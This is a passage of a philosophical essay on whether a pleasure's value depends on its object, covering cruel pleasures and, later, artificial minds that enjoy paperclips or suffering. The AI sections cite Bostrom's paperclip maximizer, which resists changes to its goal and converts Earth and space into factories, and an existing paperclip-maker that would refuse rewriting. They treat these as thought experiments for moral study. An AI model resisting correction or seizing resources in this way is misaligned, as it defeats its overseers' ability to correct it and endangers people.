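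The complaint has more force against the view that a bad object becomes worse when someone enjoys it, which is one way to keep the total equal to the sum of its parts. Massin imagines that Paul takes a pleasure worth +5 in a wine worth −5, and that the total is −2. To reach −2 by addition, we can say either that the pleasure is worth only +3 or that Paul's enjoyment lowers the wine's value to −7. Applied to John, the second option would mean that Mary's pain becomes worse when he enjoys it, even if she feels nothing different. Perhaps he insults her by enjoying it, but an insult isn't a pain, so it should be counted separately. The second option also fails if Mary is only acting, because there is then no pain to become worse.

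A critic who chooses a negative multiplier also faces the Coliseum problem in reverse, because his view implies that the enjoyment of a large enough crowd is worse than the victim's agony. Limiting how bad each spectator's enjoyment can be doesn't help, because we can always add more spectators.

### Who sets the scale of worth?

Feldman's rule needs a number for everything that anyone might enjoy. Law quotes him as saying that we can make hedonism fit our firmest judgements about good lives if we "tweak" it with assumptions about which objects are worthy of pleasure. But if we choose the numbers to fit our judgements, the theory gives us no independent reason to trust those judgements. A Victorian who found some sexual pleasure disgusting could give it a multiplier of 0.1 and then cite the theory in support of his prejudice.

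Hurka's theory bases its scale on the value of the objects themselves, and hedonists already agree that Mary's pain is bad. We can therefore conclude that enjoying her pain is enjoying something bad without a separate ranking of human activities. But we need such a ranking to conclude that a mathematician's delight in a proof is worth more than an equal delight in counting grass. Adams has to explain what makes a proof excellent, and other critics usually have to list which activities are worthwhile. So the case for letting the object affect a pleasure's value is stronger for cruel pleasures than for pleasures in worthless things.

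Even with cruelty, it can be hard to say what the object of the pleasure is. John may be pleased that Mary is in pain, or that she is getting what he thinks she deserves, or that his own toothache is mild compared with hers. These are very different objects, and he may not know which one pleases him. Defenders of object-sensitive theories can reply that this makes their rules hard to apply but not false. Still, we should be careful about judging other people's pleasures to be less valuable because of their objects.

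### Pleasure in pain that isn't real

If Mary is only acting, her pain never happened and so isn't bad, which leaves it unclear what the multiplier or penalty should be based on. The natural solution is to base it on how bad her pain would be if it were as John imagines it. This gives Moore's result that cruelty is equally odious whether the pain is real or imaginary.

Moore didn't treat all vices this way. In *The Ideal*, he says that hatred of something good is worse if the good thing really exists. So John's hatred of Mary's happiness is worse if she really is happy, but his love of her misery is equally bad whether or not she is miserable. This difference is strange, because spiteful people often have both attitudes at once and would find it hard to tell them apart.

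Basing the penalty on imagined pain also raises a question about fiction. Most people who enjoy a murder mystery are enjoying the puzzle, so their pleasure can keep its full value. But some people relish the screams in a horror film, even though they know nobody is hurt and might be sickened by a real scream. John, by contrast, believes that Mary is suffering and welcomes it. If the penalty is for welcoming suffering, the horror fans' pleasure should get a much smaller one than John's, or none at all.

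### Is it still hedonism?

Szutta and colleagues doubt that Feldman is a hedonist. They argue that if a pleasure's value depends on whether its object is worthy, he seems to admit goods besides pleasure. Feldman can reply as Fletcher did in defending Mill's higher pleasures, because he multiplies the pleasure by the worth of its object rather than adding the two.

Every pleasure is still good only if the multiplier is always above 0. A hedonist who adopts such a multiplier gives up only Bentham's claim that equal amounts of pleasure are equally good. If the multiplier is 0 or less for cruelty, he concedes the critics' main point, that pleasure in cruelty is not good, but keeps the claim that nothing other than pleasure has value.

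Hurka's theory isn't hedonism on any reading, because it implies that something other than pain can be bad in itself. Suppose that John wants Mary to suffer but feels nothing when she does. His pleasure is 0, and Feldman's multiplier leaves it at 0, so on Feldman's rule John's wish makes the world no worse unless it leads to something bad. Hurka still counts the wish as an evil. A hedonist can avoid this conclusion by using the multiplier, but can then object to John's wish only on the grounds that it might come true or that John might enjoy it.

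## Artificial minds that enjoy pointless or cruel ends

Machines with goals but no feelings may be quite ordinary, whereas a man who wants someone to suffer would usually feel something when she does. The best-known example of a machine with a pointless goal comes from the philosopher Bostrom's (2003) *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change this goal and turns first the Earth and then increasing amounts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom wanted to show that artificial minds need not share human motives. He left open whether such a mind would feel anything, and mentioned its inner conscious life only with the words "if it has one".

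### Pursuing, getting and enjoying

Pursuing a goal, having a preference satisfied and feeling pleasure usually go together in people. A woman looks for her lost ring, finds it and is delighted. A paperclip maximizer could look for steel and turn it into paperclips without feeling any pleasure. It would have pursued its goal and satisfied its preference, but a hedonist would find nothing good in what it had achieved.

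A preference can also be satisfied without anyone pursuing it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that designers could give a mind the preference that at least fourteen stars exist, which would be satisfied from the start. If preferences are just whatever helps us explain how a goal-directed system behaves, we can attribute such preferences to a machine without assuming that it is conscious.

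For a preference utilitarian, who wants as many preferences as possible to be satisfied, it may hardly matter whether the maximizer feels anything. Preference theories have their own version of the dispute about objects, though. Shulman and Bostrom note that some exclude sadistic preferences, and that some philosophers also exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting the grass on Princeton's lawns. (This relative of Rawls's happy grass-counter goes back to a 1944 article by W. T. Stace.)

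Whether any machine feels pleasure is an open question. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say it is relatively clear that some AI systems have preferences in the functional sense, but much harder to tell whether any are happy. To find out, we would need to know whether they are conscious and where the zero point between happiness and suffering lies. Behaviour is an uncertain guide. In their example, a learning program with a virtual body could come to protect an injured limb and seek out virtual painkillers. It would then meet most of the tests used for pain in animals, yet it might lack something internal that pain requires. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) ask what follows *if* we create AI systems that merit moral consideration.

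The online essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues more confidently that consciousness probably arises naturally in complex minds, since octopuses and humans both seem to have it although their last common ancestor was a very primitive flatworm. Even if so, a conscious paperclip maximizer might not enjoy its work. It might make paperclips because the sight of unused steel distresses it, and each new paperclip might bring only a moment's relief. We could easily mistake such a mind for a joyful one from the outside.

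### Three minds with equal pleasure

Suppose we have somehow settled all this and know of three artificial minds that feel pleasure of equal strength, say 100 each. One enjoys its friendships, one enjoys making ever more paperclips, and one enjoys suffering that it believes others are going through. We are setting aside the minds' effects on anyone or anything else.

| View | Friendship | Paperclips | Suffering |
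|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hedonism | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pleasure in worthless or bad things counts for a tenth | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Pleasure in bad things is itself bad | 100 | 100 | −100 |

The last two views differ on the paperclip-maker as well as the cruel mind. Someone who objects only to enjoying evil, as Hurka does, has no reason to object to enjoying paperclips, which are neither good nor evil. To value the paperclip-maker's pleasure less, we must also claim that enjoying something is worth much only if the thing itself is worth something. A critic can hold both views and give the values 100, 10 and −100.

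Sinhababu is committed to the first row. He allows that it may be hard to tell whether beings unlike us can have pleasure, but holds that if they can, "their pleasure is good". In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, he contrasts moral value with deliciousness. Delicious things need only please some perceivers, but something is good only if *every* possible moral perceiver should be pleased about it. So if he is right, the paperclip-maker's pleasure is good from our point of view as well as its own, and we should each hope for the other's pleasure. Its delight in the paperclips themselves is inaccurate, like delight at the outbreak of a war, but the inaccuracy doesn't make the delight less valuable.

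A plain hedonist can still fear a universe run by paperclip-makers. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, but also cleverer and better coordinated than everyone else, so they gradually and legally gain control of most of the future's resources, which they turn into paperclips. Nobody suffers, and people with other tastes keep large estates. Carlsmith thinks this would be a "catastrophic waste of potential", but he insists that it would be nothing like an invasion.

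His verdict doesn't show that pleasure in paperclips is worth little, because paperclips feel nothing and a galaxy full of them contains very little pleasure. The sect spends its wealth on making what it enjoys, and hardly any on creating more enjoyment. A plain hedonist would also call that a waste, and would object to a galaxy full of unread poetry for the same reason. He would rather fill the galaxy with what Carlsmith calls hedonium, matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. To find out whether the object of a pleasure matters, we have to compare equal amounts of pleasure, as the table does.

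### Choosing what a mind will enjoy

Someone who builds a mind may have to decide what it will enjoy, whereas we could only imagine replacing the cruel pleasure of Smart's lone deluded sadist with an innocent one. Parents can leave a child's tastes largely to nature, but Shulman and Bostrom observe that programmers may have no obvious "default" to defer to. They have to train the machine on one objective or another, so they might as well pick one with good consequences. Shulman and Bostrom also think a designer might avoid one danger of engineering a child's desires, that the chosen desires could conflict with deeper ones the child already has.

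If the three minds cost the same to run and feel the same pleasure, the designer doesn't need to know which row of the table is right, because friendship does at least as well as the alternatives in every row. Even a designer who is almost certain of plain hedonism has a reason to choose friendship, since she loses nothing if hedonism is true and gains something if it is false. The likely effects also favor friendship, because friends tend to help each other, while a mind that enjoys suffering has a motive to cause it.

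The choice is harder if pointless pleasure takes less computing to produce. Suppose that friendship takes a lot of computing, because each mind has to understand the others, and that the same hardware could run either 100 friends or 300 paperclip-makers. Under plain hedonism, each mind's pleasure counts as one unit, so the paperclip-makers are worth 300 and the friends 100. If pleasure in paperclips counts for only a tenth as much as pleasure in friendship, the paperclip-makers are worth 30.

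A designer who is unsure which theory is right might weight each theory's valuation by how likely she thinks that theory is. She should then choose the paperclip-makers if she gives plain hedonism more than about a 26 per cent chance of being right, since 300 × 0.26 + 30 × 0.74 is just over 100. Suppose instead that these minds enjoy imagined suffering, and that on the rival view such pleasure is bad, so that they are worth 300 if hedonism is right and −300 if the rival view is. She should then choose them only if she is more than two-thirds confident in hedonism. So people who can't decide between these theories may still have good reason to treat pointless and cruel pleasures very differently.

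That calculation assumes that we should treat doubts about ethics like doubts about facts, which is controversial. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar choice between using resources for existing humans and using them to create "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They note that on some ways of dealing with moral uncertainty, we should give all the resources to the new minds even if we think this is probably a mistake. They find it more plausible that we should set some aside for humans. A designer could likewise divide her hardware, and run some minds that enjoy friendship even if the calculation favoured minds that enjoy paperclips.

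### Very large numbers

These sums could involve enormous populations. Bostrom points out that once someone has built an artificial mind, making another copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom add that digital minds might run thousands of times faster than ours, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

Artificial minds might also feel more pleasure than humans do. Human pleasures fade with boredom and tolerance, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution favored intense pain more than intense pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer of artificial minds would not face this constraint, and might be able to make pleasures as intense as the worst torments.

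At this scale, a difference in value too small to notice in one life becomes very large. Suppose that pleasure in paperclips is worth 99 per cent as much as equally intense pleasure in friendship. If a trillion minds enjoy paperclips when they could have enjoyed friendship just as much, the loss equals the entire pleasure of ten billion of them, which is more than the number of people alive today. Our intuitions about Porky or the grass-counter can at best rule out a figure as low as 10 per cent, and they aren't precise enough to distinguish 99 per cent from 100.

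### Changing a mind that already exists

All this concerns minds that nobody has made yet. A paperclip-maker that already exists would refuse to become a lover of friendship, even if we promised it just as much pleasure afterwards, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Bostrom explains this kind of resistance with the example of a friend who cares about you. The friend will not take a pill that would make him want to hurt you, because he judges the pill by the wishes he has now.

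To a plain hedonist, rewriting such a mind to take equal pleasure in better things does it neither good nor harm. If the objects of pleasure matter, its pleasure becomes more valuable. A preference utilitarian may say that we have thwarted its only desire, and someone who believes in rights may think that we shouldn't rewrite a mind without its consent, whatever the benefits. Bostrom and Shulman hold that designing AI systems to have particular motivations is not generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be. They also warn that consent isn't a reliable safeguard when a designer can engineer it. Bradley and Saad argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them endanger us. This is a strong practical reason to choose a mind's pleasures carefully before it exists, when there is nobody to wrong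 by choosing.

### Imaginary victims for a cruel mind

An artificial agent could have a preference for others' suffering without enjoying it. A program trained to make its opponents as miserable as possible might do so without feeling anything. But if someone built a mind that did enjoy tormenting others, perhaps as the villain of a game, and we were unwilling to delete or rewrite it, could we give it victims who don't suffer?

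Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar case. They think that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment, but that contented digital actors could play characters in pain, as human actors do. Systems that imitate suffering without being conscious might also be acceptable. The cruel mind could then have its pleasure without anyone being hurt. A plain hedonist should welcome this arrangement, and someone who gives cruel pleasure a small positive value should mildly approve. Someone who thinks cruel pleasure is bad in itself has to say that the arrangement creates something bad, even though every conscious being involved is content.

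The arrangement would be hard to keep harmless. Bostrom and Shulman make an exception for "method acting", in which a digital actor plays a character so thoroughly that it creates a model of the character that suffers, even though the actor feels no discomfort. A clever sadist would demand a convincing performance, and the more closely the actors imitate a mind in agony, the greater the risk that they create a mind that suffers.

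If the cruel mind wants real suffering, the actors also give it pleasure without satisfying its preference, though only a preference theorist will object to that. Bostrom and Shulman mention another possible objection, that even the appearance of deliberately inflicting suffering offends against dignity. Perhaps it does, but this is an objection to staging the show, and it would apply equally if the mind watching took no pleasure in it.

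### Is it parochial to look down on paperclips?

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* compares an AI's desire to make a paperclip with a man's desire for a luxury wristwatch, and finds that neither, considered alone, is more worthy than the other. On this view, achieving either goal matters because it may satisfy someone, which is a reason not to dismiss the paperclip-maker's pleasure just because its tastes are so unlike ours. Carlsmith makes a related point about tolerance. A liberal society leaves his neighbours alone when they collect stamps, listen to noise music, or have sex with other men, and he asks why it should treat lovers of paperclips differently.

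Tolerating a pleasure doesn't settle whether it has value, since we can defend a man's right to watch bad television and still think he could spend his evenings better. Carlsmith would leave a peaceful civilisation of paperclippers mostly alone, although he much prefers joy, understanding, beauty and love to paperclips. He distinguishes meaningless ends from evil ones, and would not extend the same tolerance to sadists who want to use their backyards as torture chambers.

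The comparison with the watch is more troubling for critics. They can answer the charge of prejudice against machines by saying that they judge a pleasure by its object, and would think just as little of a human being who cared only for paperclips. But then they must be equally strict about pleasure in watches, or explain the difference. They might say that the man with the watch admires its workmanship. The paperclip-maker, though, may admire how economically a single piece of wire holds forty pages together, which we miss if we describe its pleasure as pleasure in "paperclips".

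The essay also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who warns against picturing artificial minds as our children, making strange art of their own. He thinks we could just as well picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. The essay replies that AI systems learn from human writing, so their ends are unlikely to be that alien. If so, pure paperclip-makers may be rare. But AI systems can also learn about cruelty from human writing, and an end that is familiar to us may still not deserve to be enjoyed.

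The charge of parochialism is much weaker when the end is cruel, since suffering is bad for whoever suffers, whatever their species and even if they are a machine. A mind that enjoys making paperclips could challenge us in return by asking what is so valuable about friendship. We could answer that friends can be better or worse off, while paperclips can't. That is a good answer, but it doesn't explain the value of pure mathematics, since a theorem can't be better or worse off either.
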